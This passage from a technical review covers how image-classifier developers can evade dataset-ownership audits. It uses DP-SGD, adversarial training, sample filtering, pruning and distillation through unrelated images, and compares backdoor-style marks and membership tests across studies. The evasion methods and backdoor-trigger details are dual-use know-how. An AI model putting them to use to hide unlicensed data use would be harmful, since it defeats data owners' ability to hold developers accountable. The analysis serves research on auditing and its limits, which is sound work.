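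The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be the set of models for which a test reports that a certain example was in the training data. If the example was there, the probability of landing in *S* is the test's true positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ *e*^*ε* · false positive rate + *δ*.

The table shows the highest true positive rate that this permits, leaving out *δ*.

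| *ε* | At a false positive rate of 1% | At a false positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 8 | No limit | 30% |
| 32 | No limit | No limit |

At *ε* = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused examples can find at most about 2.7% of the used ones. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this as forcing every test to have either many false positives or little power to detect used examples. The limit is the false positive rate multiplied by *e*^*ε*, so at a false positive rate of 1% it disappears once *ε* exceeds about 4.6. At *ε* = 32, the multiplier is about 80 trillion, and the formula permits a perfect test at any false positive rate an auditor could measure. Values between 4.6 and 32 still limit an auditor who must avoid nearly all false accusations, which is why *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness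 in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) maintains that *ε* = 8 offers some protection.

The limit applies to every possible test, including one by an auditor who can inspect the weights and knows all the other training examples. Extra queries do not help, because the noise is already in the weights. If a developer instead adds noise to a deployed model's answers, an auditor may be able to average it out over repeated queries.

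Membership tests often do badly even where the formula sets no limit. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier with an *ε* of 100, which kept 92% of its ordinary training accuracy. At a false positive rate of 5%, their test found only 8% to 9% of the members. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) attributes such results to how little a real attacker knows. The formula assumes an attacker who knows every other record, while a real one has only a general idea of the data and must average over many possible training sets.

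*Stolen Memories* (2019), which tested a stronger attack on the model's internals, warns that the practical benefits of a large *ε* "cannot be taken for granted". This applies especially to provenance audits, because if a developer trained only on the protected dataset, the dataset's owner knows the entire training set and is much closer to the worst case than an ordinary attacker.

### Why a shared mark escapes the guarantee

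The guarantee covers one example at a time. To extend it to *k* examples, one can change them one by one and apply the definition at each step, which multiplies the factor *e*^*ε* by itself *k* times. Leaving out *δ*, which also grows, the limit becomes

true positive rate ≤ *e*^(*kε*) · false positive rate.

The guarantee of differential privacy weakens when several records are related, for example because they come from the same person. Researchers call this group privacy, and Abadi and colleagues describe the weakening as graceful. For a dataset owner's mark, however, almost none of the guarantee remains. With *ε* = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, five marked examples are enough to remove the limit on how often an audit can detect the mark, and an owner who marks a tenth of CIFAR-10 marks 5,000.

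The same thing happens within a training step. If 13 of the 128 images in a batch carry the owner's trigger, clipping limits each image's contribution to the weight update to *C*, but the 13 contributions may point in the same direction and add up to as much as 13*C*. The noise in that direction is typically only *σC*, and *σ* is often around 1, so noise that hides one image leaves the shared trigger easy to learn. Details unique to individual photographs do not add up in this way, because they pull the weights in different directions.

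An internal-feature audit that pools many examples can also succeed despite the guarantee. Data-use auditing measures how often the published version of an image gets a higher membership score than the withheld one. If the guarantee covers swapping one version for the other, the published version scores higher with probability at most *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*), again leaving out *δ*. That limit is 73% at *ε* = 1, but an audit of 1,000 pairs can detect use if the published version scores higher in only 52.7% of them. To rule out detection, the developer would need an *ε* of about 0.1. Whether DP-SGD defeats such audits at more ordinary settings has to be determined by experiment.

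### What happened in experiments

Three studies tested DP-SGD against dataset audits, with results that at first look contradictory.

| Study | Privacy setting | Accuracy lost (points) | Internal-feature audits | Backdoor marks with a target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | *ε* = 32 or 64 | 14–22 | 4 of 4 failed at 32, 3 of 4 at 64 | Trigger worked 100% of the time |
| Du and colleagues | *σ* = 0.8 or 1.0, with augmentation | 11–49 | Not tested with DP-SGD | Audits lost little accuracy |
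| Zhu and colleagues | *ε* = 2 | 1–7 | 2 of 3 still detected the data at a threshold of 0.01 | Trigger worked 73–96% of the time |

In the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, the membership score fell from 0.62 to 0.48 at *ε* = 32, and data-use auditing used up all its pairs without reaching a verdict. Rapid's score fell from 0.66 to 0.40, which counts as evasion in the benchmark. But Rapid's score was only 0.22 for data that an ordinary model had not been trained on, so some evidence may have survived. To check, the owner would need to compare the 0.40 with Rapid's score for an independent model also trained with DP-SGD.

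Both poison-label marks survived, including the untargeted one, which caused errors on 84% of triggered images. The clean-label untargeted mark did not survive: the model misclassified 35% of triggered images, but also 33% of ordinary ones. ZeroMark, which never submits the trigger to the model, failed with a p-value of 1 even though the trigger still worked every time. An owner willing to reveal the trigger by submitting it would have caught the developer.

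On unmarked data, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 70.2% at *ε* = 64 and to 68.5% at *ε* = 32. No DP-SGD run stayed within the benchmark's ten-point limit on accuracy loss, so none counted as a successful evasion. When training started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy still fell by 15 to 20 points at *ε* = 64. Data-use auditing now detected the data, though it needed 99% of the pairs with full outputs and 89% with labels alone.

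Du and colleagues tested eight kinds of mark on three image collections and two model architectures. They report that augmentation and DP-SGD together lowered audit accuracy (how often the audits detected the mark correctly) by at most 5.6 points, but their table shows a fall of 7.4 points for a mark that alters the colours of images. The table also repeats figures across different datasets and architectures, which suggests copying errors. The general finding is still believable, because model accuracy fell sharply while most marks remained detectable. In one case, model accuracy fell from 83% to 51% and the audit still succeeded 92% of the time.

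Zhu and colleagues used a much stricter budget, *ε* = 2, but their models were still 87% to 94% accurate. The target-label trigger worked 77% of the time and Narcissus 73%. They explain that DP-SGD limits the influence of each example but not the combined effect of many examples with the same trigger. Radioactive data failed, with a p-value of 0.82. MeFA, which pools membership inference over 100 examples, still detected the data with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁷. ML Auditor, which uses the same design as data-use auditing, gave a p-value of 10⁻²⁶, which is stronger evidence than it gave without DP-SGD.

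If the stated budgets were comparable, the strictest setting should have hurt accuracy most and left the least evidence of memorisation, but the opposite happened. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they kept accuracy so high. They may have used less noise than an *ε* of 2 normally requires, or started from a model trained on other data. Loss of accuracy is a better guide here than *ε* to whether an audit will work. Internal-feature audits mostly failed when DP-SGD lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points, but most of them worked when the drop was only a few points.

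In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) used DP-SGD at *ε* = 3 to train models with a watermark of only 100 out-of-place images, such as traffic signs among the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The model had to memorise these images individually, and DP-SGD sharply reduced the watermark's success on all three image collections. The watermark was meant to prove ownership of a model, but a dataset owner who relied on a few out-of-place images would face the same problem. Putting the same trigger on thousands of images is much safer.

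### The same p-value, two verdicts

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, dataset inference gave a p-value of 0.044 when the model was trained with DP-SGD. They count this as successful evasion because it is above their threshold of 0.01. It would count as detection at the 0.05 threshold used by Shao and colleagues, but would fall well short of detection at the 0.001 that Szyller and Asokan require for dataset inference.

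The number is also less reliable than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues report the harmonic mean of three runs, which small values dominate. A result of 0.044 could come from one run at 0.015 and two near 1, in which case the audit would have failed twice even at a threshold of 0.05. In the fine-tuning test by Shao and colleagues, dataset inference gave 0.06 without evasion and 0.05 with DP-SGD, so the audit was already close to failing before the developer tried to evade it.

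Some of these audits would still succeed with a lenient threshold, but innocent developers could then be accused. The benchmark's control run of dataset inference had a p-value of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would have produced a false accusation. Stricter thresholds are therefore easier to defend for this test, and at those thresholds DP-SGD weakens it enough to matter.

### Privacy protection and evasion

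A developer may have good reasons to use DP-SGD that are unrelated to audits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to take appropriate technical measures to protect personal data. It does not prescribe DP-SGD, but a hospital that trains a model on patient records could reasonably choose it. Researchers first developed membership inference as an attack on privacy. DP-SGD cannot block that attack while permitting audits that use membership inference, because a data owner auditing a model performs the same calculation as someone trying to find out whether a particular patient was treated at the hospital.

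An auditor therefore cannot treat DP-SGD as a sign of guilt, though the circumstances in which it is used may be informative. A developer who gives up 17 points of accuracy to protect photographs of animals and vehicles has more to explain than a hospital protecting patient records.

Szyller and Asokan looked for settings that would satisfy both private training and ownership checks, but found "no sweet spot". They could avoid the conflict by redesigning the ownership check so that it didn't depend on anything private training changes. This suits a company that wants to mark its own model and controls the training, but a dataset owner does not control training and can act only before release.

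Privacy and auditing are easier to reconcile for the owner of a large dataset. Differential privacy hides whether one patient's record was in the data, but not whether the developer used the hospital's whole collection, so a mark shared by thousands of records can reveal that use without revealing whether any one record was included. For people with only a few examples, the guarantee that protects their privacy also makes it very hard to prove that the developer used their data. If a photographer has 20 pictures in a training set of millions and the developer uses an *ε* of 0.1, group privacy limits any test to finding about 7% of such cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

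## Adversarial training and training that resists planted marks

DP-SGD usually leaves shared triggers intact. A developer can also try adversarial training, which teaches the model to ignore small changes to its inputs, or sample splitting, which tries to find the marked examples and learn less from them. Adversarial training has worked better in experiments, and it can also weaken dataset inference, which doesn't rely on planted marks.

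### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In adversarial training, the developer trains on such inputs with their original labels, so that the model learns to resist them. Formally, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average, over all training examples (*x*, *y*), of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *r* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ].

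Here *f* is the model with weights *θ*, *L* is its loss, *δ* is a change to the image, and *r* is the most that *δ* may alter any pixel. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. The two steps alternate throughout training because every adjustment creates new weak points.

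Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical. A quick approximation called FGSM takes one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and a stronger one called PGD takes several smaller steps. Both require extra gradient calculations for every batch, which slows training.

Zhu and colleagues describe a universal version, in which a single *δ* has to damage the model's answers on all images. A backdoor trigger is this kind of change, so the universal version targets planted marks more directly. Using it in their distillation attack more than tripled the computation required.

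Many developers use adversarial training for security, without considering audits. Szyller and Asokan imagine a company that buys marked data from a supplier and trains adversarially to protect its model from attacks. This would unintentionally weaken the supplier's mark. They suggest that suppliers tell customers in advance which kinds of training their marks cannot withstand.

### Evening out the distances

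Dataset inference relies on training examples lying further from the decision boundary than unseen ones. Maini and colleagues motivated the method with a linear model, which also shows how adversarial training can remove this difference.

In that model, ordinary training computes the weights by multiplying each example by its label (+1 or −1) and adding the results. In a dimension that contains only noise with standard deviation *σ*, the sum over *m* examples is typically about *σ*√*m* in size. This leftover weight is slightly aligned with the noise in each training example, and across *D* noise dimensions it creates an average gap of *Dσ*² between training and fresh examples.

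For a linear classifier, the most damaging change shifts every dimension by *r* against the sign of its weight. Each adversarial example therefore also pulls every weight towards zero by *r*, and over *m* examples the pull can add up to *mr*. It outweighs the noise if

*mr* > *σ*√*m*, which is the same as *r* > *σ*/√*m*.

The right-hand side is about 0.001 for 50,000 examples and a *σ* of 0.25, values that Szyller and colleagues describe as close to CIFAR-10's. Their experiments used an *r* of 10/255, or about 0.039, which is 35 times as large. The noise weights then stay near zero, and the gap almost disappears.

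The calculation also shows why accuracy suffers. A useful dimension with an average value of *u* in one class and −*u* in the other would normally get a weight of *mu*. The same pull reduces this to *m*(*u* − *r*), so features weaker than *r* are removed along with the noise, even though they help to predict the label.

Real networks are not linear, so the argument has to be tested experimentally. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's data, with the owner's architecture, and changed only the training method, to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the scores of private and public examples fell from 1.59 to 0.12, and the p-value rose from 10⁻²¹ to 0.15. Accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the p-value rose from 10⁻³¹ to 0.43 and accuracy fell from 73% to 60%. They note that newer forms of adversarial training lose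 less accuracy, and that a developer with additional data might recover some of it by fine-tuning.

Letting Blind Walk move further from each image did not rescue the audit. Across four maximum lengths, the p-value stayed between 0.08 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100. An innocent model, trained on a different half of CIFAR-10, had a gap of 1.14, almost ten times that of the guilty model. An owner who accepted weak enough evidence to catch the guilty model would therefore also accuse the innocent one.

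Other researchers have had mixed results with the same audit.

| Study and data | p-value after adversarial training | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Szyller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Szyller and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 0.43 | 13 |
| Shao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 and 0.18 | 4 |
| Shao and colleagues, ImageNet subset | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 9–10 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁴ | 8 |
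| Szyller and Asokan, CIFAR-10 | Below 10⁻³⁰ | 4 |

The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement, since Szyller and colleagues used 10 private examples and Zhu and colleagues used 100. As the owner pools more examples, a small remaining gap becomes more significant, but so does the misleading gap in an innocent model.

Szyller and Asokan's result probably has a different cause. They studied an owner who protects their own model and trains it adversarially, so the regression model that scores the distances had learned from an adversarially trained network, whereas in the other experiments it had learned from an ordinary one. If this explains the result, an owner who suspects adversarial training could adversarially train a second reference model, but none of these studies tests that.

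### Why faint marks fade

Suppose the owner's mark is a faint pattern *t* that changes no pixel by more than *r*. The owner adds it to some pictures of birds and keeps the label "bird". Ordinary training turns the pattern into an extra cue for "bird". Adversarial training that permits changes of up to *r* per pixel can subtract *t* from those pictures, so the model has to recognise the birds without the pattern. It can also add *t* to a picture of a cat, which the model still has to classify as "cat". As soon as the model begins to rely on the pattern, adding or removing it becomes an effective attack, and training corrects the weakness.

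If the mark is somewhat stronger than *r*, the permitted changes can cancel only part of it. By this argument, the mark should weaken but may still be detectable.

Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial training against Narcissus, which alters each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255. The training cut Narcissus's success rate from 87% to 10%. Isotope, which faintly blends one unrelated picture into the marked images, also failed, as its p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.22. The model's accuracy fell by about ten points both times.

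Radioactive data did even worse in experiments by Szyller and Asokan. They used a black-box version of the test, which compares the model's loss on marked and unmarked copies of an image. Adversarial training cut the difference from 0.202 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10, and to 0.001 or less on two other image datasets. They argue that marked images resemble adversarial examples, so they no longer stand out when every training image is one. Even when they exempted the marked images from adversarial training, which a dataset owner could not arrange in practice, the difference was only 0.004.

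### Why large triggers with changed labels survive

A black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of a picture can change a pixel by up to 255 steps. Shao and colleagues blend in a trigger at a weight of 20%, which can change a pixel by up to 51 steps. An adversarial change of about 10 steps is too small to hide either mark.

Changing the labels also makes the model more likely to learn the trigger. When the owner adds the trigger to a picture of a cat and labels it "dog", the picture's content doesn't match the label, and the trigger is the only cue that the mislabelled images share. Adversarial training still minimises the error on the given labels, so a model that ignored the trigger would have to memorise these images one by one or get them all wrong. With a clean-label mark, the model can ignore the trigger and still answer correctly.

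In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a checkerboard trigger with changed labels kept a 100% success rate. The marks that survived in these experiments had both strong triggers and changed labels, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Szyller and Asokan found that even their watermark of 100 out-of-place images, which DP-SGD had nearly erased, survived adversarial training. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97% before and after. But the watermark lowered the model's accuracy on adversarial examples from 82% to 65%. The researchers suggest that the randomly labelled images made it easier for an attacker to find a change that fools the model.

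### Results across nine audits

Shao and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial training, one that generates its examples with FGSM alone and one that combines three attack methods. The table also includes ASD, a sample-splitting method. Bold type means the audit failed under the benchmark's cut-offs, without taking the loss of accuracy into account.

| Audit (measure) | No attack | FGSM only | Three methods | ASD |
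|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (score) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | **0.20** |
| Rapid (score) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | **0.02** |
| Dataset inference (p-value) | 10⁻²⁵ | **0.09** | **0.18** | **0.11** |
| Data-use auditing (share of pairs needed, full outputs) | 17% | 79% | 99% | **100%** |
| Backdoor mark with a target label (success rate) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Untargeted mark, poison-label (success rate) | 87% | 88% | 77% | 90% |
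| Untargeted mark, clean-label (success rate) | 75% | **31%** | **28%** | 45% |
| ZeroMark (p-value) | 10⁻¹³⁷ | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Domain watermark (success rate) | 67% | **2%** | **1%** | **0%** |
| Change in accuracy, unmarked data (points) | – | −4 | −4 | −21 |
| Change in accuracy, all tests (points) | – | −2 to −10 | −3 to −12 | +2 to −28 |

Adversarial training, either with FGSM or with three methods combined, defeated four audits and lowered accuracy on unmarked data by only about four points. Accuracy fell least when defeating the domain watermark, by two or three points. It fell most with the clean-label untargeted mark, by 9.8 points with FGSM and 12.3 with the three methods combined, so only the FGSM result stays within the benchmark's ten-point limit. With both versions of training, the model given the clean-label mark made about as many mistakes on ordinary images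 as on triggered ones.

As with DP-SGD, ZeroMark failed although the trigger itself still worked, here at least 96% of the time.

The three-method version came close to defeating two more audits. Data-use auditing needed 99% of its pairs to reach a verdict. In the other audit, the membership score of 0.53 counts as detection but is slightly lower than the benchmark's score for unused data.

Rapid's score rose slightly, which suggests that adversarial training does not hide every sign of membership. Szyller and Asokan cite Song, Shokri and Mittal, who found that robust models can be more vulnerable to membership inference. This is plausible because adversarial training makes the model fit a neighbourhood around each training image. However, as with the image filters, the rise may be partly due to the model being less accurate. On ImageNet, Rapid's score fell from 0.98 to about 0.9.

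Other results also changed on that collection, where Shao and colleagues trained a transformer, a newer type of network, on 100 classes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7 to 12.5 points, and dataset inference still detected the data. The FGSM version even defeated the target-label mark, reducing its success rate to 38%, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points. The mark's success rate stayed at 100% under the three-method version, so its failure under FGSM may be due more to that one training run than to the mark.

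Starting from a pretrained model helped the developer keep accuracy, but it also helped the clean-label untargeted mark survive. After adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only two to five points across the tests. The mark kept a success rate of 65%, and the audit detected it with a p-value of 10⁻⁹⁰. ZeroMark and the domain watermark still failed. Shao and colleagues do not explain why the clean-label mark survived fine-tuning but not training from scratch.

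### Separating marked examples from clean ones

A developer who could identify the marked examples would not need to make the whole model resistant to small changes. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe training-time defences in general as ways of splitting a dataset into a clean pool and a polluted pool. Their own method, ASD, re-sorts the examples during training, using the model's loss on each example and a second test inspired by meta-learning, which studies how models learn. They report that ASD successfully defended against six backdoor attacks.

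High loss can reveal a wrong label. A model that has begun to learn what cats look like will have a high loss on a cat labelled "dog". A clean-label mark doesn't produce this signal, because the image's label is correct. Unmarked but unusual images, such as a cat photographed from behind, can also have high loss, and a model needs these to do well on difficult cases. Stricter sorting by loss can therefore remove more marks, but it also discards more useful data.

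In the benchmark, all three marks that cause misclassification remained detectable after ASD. Even with the clean-label mark, which the table shows at only 45%, the model made three times as many mistakes on triggered images as on ordinary ones. ASD also reduced accuracy on unmarked data from 88% to 67%, perhaps because it set aside good examples when there were no marked ones to find.

ASD was more effective against audits it was not designed to defeat. All four internal-feature audits failed, probably because the model learned less from the examples in the polluted pool. However, only its evasions of data-use auditing and ZeroMark count under the ten-point limit. The model's accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%, depending on which marks the data contained, so a developer who does not know what the owner planted could not predict the loss of accuracy. ASD also needs some clean data.

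Meta-Sift, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, selects a subset of the data that appears clean before the final model's training begins, and the developer trains only on that subset. When Zhu and colleagues set the subset to half of the dataset, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points. Seven of eleven audits failed at their thresholds, including dataset inference, radioactive data and the domain watermark. Discarding half the images may explain some of these failures, since an owner who tests with examples from the original dataset will pick many that the model never saw.

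The target-label mark survived at 99.7%, Narcissus at 49% and another clean-label mark at 82%. Zhu and colleagues write, citing Meta-Sift, that automatic cleaning easily filters out wrongly labelled examples, but the 99.7% result in their own test contradicts this. They attribute the failure to the high share of marked images (10%) and say that a few missed examples can be enough to plant the behaviour.

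Suppose an owner marks 5,000 of 50,000 images and the developer keeps 25,000. Choosing at random would leave about 2,500 marked images, or 10% of the training set. To reduce the share to 1%, the sorter would have to exclude all but 250 of the 5,000 marked images. Even that might not be enough, because in experiments by Pan and colleagues, a classifier learned a trigger well when 1% of its training images carried it.

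## Changing the weights after training

A developer can also train on the protected dataset normally and try to remove the evidence afterwards. By then the model has learned the owner's mark and memorised some of the data, so the developer has to change the weights enough to remove those traces without ruining the model. Adjusting the existing model usually leaves some audits working. Training a new model on the old one's outputs for unrelated images is far more effective, at least for image classifiers.

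### Fine-tuning, pruning and trigger repair

In fine-tuning on clean data, the developer continues training on images that the owner never marked, hoping that the model's response to the trigger fades. But training mainly corrects mistakes, and a model with a planted trigger makes no unusual mistakes on images that lack it, so clean images provide little signal for removing the response.

Pruning deletes little-used parts of the model, so it could remove the mark if some of those parts serve only the trigger. Trigger repair is more direct. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern probably resembles a planted trigger, and the developer can retrain the model to ignore it.

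Du and colleagues tested fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. They used two architectures and marked 10% of the images. The table gives the range across the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

| Mark | Audit accuracy with no attack | Points lost to fine-tuning | Points lost to Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
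| Target label, poison-label | 92–97% | 0–11 | 4–11 |
| Target label, clean-label | 74–87% | 0–18 | 0–17 |
| Untargeted, poison-label | 85–89% | 4–9 | 7–14 |
| Untargeted, clean-label | 80–85% | 2–4 | 7–12 |
| Radioactive data | 94–96% | 2–9 | 1–6 |
| Colour change | 93–95% | 8–16 | 6–15 |

Audits using radioactive data or poison-label marks with a target label lost at most 11.3 points and were still right at least 84% of the time. Audits using clean-label marks with a target label started lower and fell further. On PubFig, they were right only 67% to 70% of the time after either attack. Fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of those PubFig models by 5 to 8 points, but it barely lowered model accuracy on the two CIFAR collections.

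Neural Cleanse weakened untargeted marks at least as much as it weakened poison-label marks with a target. This is surprising, because untargeted marks have no single target label for its search to find. Du and colleagues do not explain the result. The search may have found some other weakness, and the retraining that fixed it may have disturbed the mark too.

Damaging the network more heavily doesn't reliably evade audits. Zhu and colleagues deleted half of a classifier's parameters and then fine-tuned it on unrelated images. Accuracy fell by about eight points, and six of eleven audits still detected the data. A checkerboard trigger with changed labels still worked 99% of the time. Radioactive data was no longer detected (p = 0.53), although it had survived fine-tuning alone, a much milder change, in experiments by Du and colleagues.

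### Pruned video models

Yuan and colleagues tested their video audit, VICTOR, against fine-tuning and pruning. The owner overlays a smooth noise pattern on every frame of about 1% of the videos and keeps the labels correct. The owner then publishes these altered versions and withholds the originals. For a reference group of other videos, the owner publishes the originals and withholds altered versions.

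At the audit, the owner measures how much the noise lowers the suspect model's confidence in the correct label. An independent model should lose about the same amount of confidence in both groups. A model trained on the published dataset should lose less confidence in one group, because its training data included the altered versions from that group. The owner tests for that difference at a threshold of 0.01. Like data-use auditing, VICTOR depends on memorisation and does not train the model to give a special response.

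Without evasion, VICTOR identified all ten guilty models for each of three architectures, on both HMDB-51 (nearly 7,000 videos) and UCF-101 (more than 13,000). It produced no false positives in 100 checks per architecture and dataset, though these covered only ten innocent models. The table shows how many of the ten guilty models it identified after each attack, with one figure per architecture, and the change in accuracy relative to a model trained on unaltered data.

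| Attack | HMDB-51, models caught | HMDB-51, accuracy (points) | UCF-101, models caught | UCF-101, accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on similar videos | 8, 10, 9 | −2 to −5 | 10, 9, 10 | 0 to −4 |
| Pruning 40% of the model | 5, 1, 6 | −37 to −42 | 10, 9, 10 | −58 to −62 |

Pruning badly weakened the audit on HMDB-51 but hardly affected it on UCF-101. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of HMDB-51, which produces weaker models whose accuracy becomes extremely low after pruning. The audit's design may also contribute. If a model gives both versions of a video less probability than random guessing would, VICTOR counts the pair as evidence that the model was not trained on the data, to avoid flagging models that are merely inaccurate. A model badly damaged by pruning will often meet this condition. The developer gains little from passing the audit this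 way, because a model that has lost 40 points of accuracy is hardly worth deploying.

Stopping training after ten passes over the data also weakened VICTOR, which then caught only three to five of the ten models on HMDB-51, but the models lost 16 to 36 points of accuracy. On a collection of more than 160,000 videos, VICTOR still caught every model trained on the protected data after the developer blurred or filtered the videos or added similar noise to a tenth of them.

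### Distillation through unrelated images

Distillation hides little if the student learns from the owner's images. Zhu and colleagues tried this against four audits, and all four still detected the data because the marked images remained in the training set and the teacher's outputs for them still contained the planted behaviour. A variant that trains the student on images from a generator also failed against all four. The generator searches for images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, and images containing the trigger fit that description well.

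One method uses photographs unrelated to the protected dataset. A teacher model trains on the owner's data and learns the mark along with the rest of the data. It then labels the unrelated photographs. A student model with fresh weights learns from those labels, and the developer deploys the student.

This works because a good audit signal is unique to the protected dataset and subtle enough that ordinary images don't trigger it. The teacher's outputs on unrelated photographs therefore contain little trace of it.

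The argument can be put more exactly. Let *f* be the teacher and *g* a model that learned the same task from other data, and suppose that

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every unrelated image *x* that the student sees.

A student trained on *f*'s answers is then identical to one trained in the same way on *g*'s answers, so no test of the student could reveal which teacher it had. Real teachers meet this condition only approximately, and any remaining difference can provide some evidence of which one was used.

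The task itself transfers because a teacher's outputs on unfamiliar pictures are still informative. For example, ImageNet lacks CIFAR-10's deer class but includes gazelles and hartebeests. If the teacher classifies a gazelle as mostly "deer" and partly "horse", the student learns something about how the teacher recognises deer and horses.

The student also inherits little of the teacher's memorisation, because it is never trained on the owner's images. The student's loss on test images was typically less than twice its loss on training images, while the teacher's was over a thousand times higher. Zhu and colleagues note that a gap as small as the student's is within the normal variation between subsets of data.

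The developer's choice of unrelated images affects accuracy more than evasion. Zhu and colleagues select photographs that resemble the protected classes and on which the teacher agrees with an independent vision-language model, a system trained to match pictures with text. Agreement suggests that the teacher is responding to what the picture shows rather than to a mark. A student reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these photographs, 92% with random ImageNet photographs and 67% with traffic signs. The success rate of Narcissus was below 10% in all three cases.

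Some of the mark can still pass to the student through the teacher's probabilities. When the student learned only from the teacher's top label for each image, Narcissus worked 1% to 2% of the time, but accuracy stayed below 85%. The full probabilities carry much more information about the task, but also more about the mark. Zhu and colleagues therefore train the student to give stable answers under the kinds of distortion that most mislead the teacher, a method related to adversarial training that takes less computation.

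### Eleven audits before and after

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven audits on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They removed every class that Tiny ImageNet shares with ImageNet from the pool of unrelated photographs. A success rate above 30% or a p-value below 0.01 counts as detection. They count only errors that the trigger causes, so an unmarked model usually scores close to zero rather than the 10% that random guessing would give.

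| Audit (measure) | CIFAR-10, teacher | CIFAR-10, student | Tiny ImageNet, teacher | Tiny ImageNet, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard trigger, target label (success rate) | 100% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Checkerboard trigger, random labels (success rate) | 96% | 2% | 76% | 5% |
| Label-Consistent, clean-label (success rate) | 96% | 4% | 35% | 4% |
| Narcissus, clean-label (success rate) | 87% | 5% | 57% | 12% |
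| Radioactive data (p-value) | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| Colour change (p-value) | 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.00 |
| Domain watermark (p-value) | 10⁻²² | 1.00 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
| Isotope (p-value) | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| ML Auditor (p-value) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.78 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| Dataset inference (p-value) | 0.002 | 0.48 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.45 |
| MeFA (p-value) | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.00 | 10⁻²⁶ | 1.00 |

Every audit detected the teacher but not the student. All the students would have gone undetected even at a threshold of 0.05. Narcissus's 12% on Tiny ImageNet is not evidence that the mark survived, because Zhu and colleagues found a similar rate in unmarked models. Its trigger misleads many classifiers, including unmarked ones.

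The student lost about one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and usually two to three on Tiny ImageNet. The whole process took about 12 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. Zhu and colleagues also tried four of the audits on larger and newer architectures and got similar results.

Specialised datasets are a harder test because everyday photographs resemble them less. The students still evaded every audit tried on six such datasets, but they lost more accuracy, two to six points across facial expressions, medical scans, traffic signs, artistic pictures and sketches. Dataset inference came closest to detecting a student, with a p-value of 0.08 on the sketches.

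Accuracy on these collections also shows that the developer keeps much of the benefit of the protected data. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet's subjects, an ordinary ImageNet model was 33% accurate and the students were 63% to 65% accurate. The extra 30 points came from the owner's images, through the teacher.

A developer might distil a model this way without thinking about audits. The students resisted small adversarial changes and random noise better than their teachers did, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the method for that purpose alone. As with DP-SGD and adversarial training, evidence that a developer used distillation would not prove that they meant to hide anything.

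### Where the rival attacks fail

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with nine others on CIFAR-10, and each of the nine failed against at least one audit. Two of the nine, Meta-Sift and DP-SGD, act before training ends, and a third purifies incoming queries. DP-SGD left eight audits working, and query purification left seven. The table covers the methods that change or distil a trained model.

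| Method | What it does | Audits still working (of 11) | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Deletes parts of the model, then fine-tunes it | 6 | 86–87% |
| I-BAU | Finds changes that mislead the model on many images, then trains them away | 2 | 84–93% |
| NAD | Uses a fine-tuned copy to retrain the original | 8 | 87–92% |
| BCU | Distils into a partly altered copy of the original | 2 | 92–93% |
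| ABD | Distils while filtering out images that might set off a backdoor | 1 | 83–93% |
| IPRemoval | Distils through generated images | 1 | 83–88% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | Distils through selected unrelated images | 0 | 93–94% |

NAD and BCU start the student from the teacher's weights, which keeps accuracy up but also helps the student recover the teacher's hidden behaviour. Zhu and colleagues describe them as enhanced fine-tuning. To check this, they measured the loss at steps along a path from the teacher's weights to the student's. For their own method, the loss peaked sharply along the path, which suggests that the student solves the task differently from the teacher. For NAD there was no such peak. Giving NAD some clean data from the same task helped only a little, as six audits still worked.

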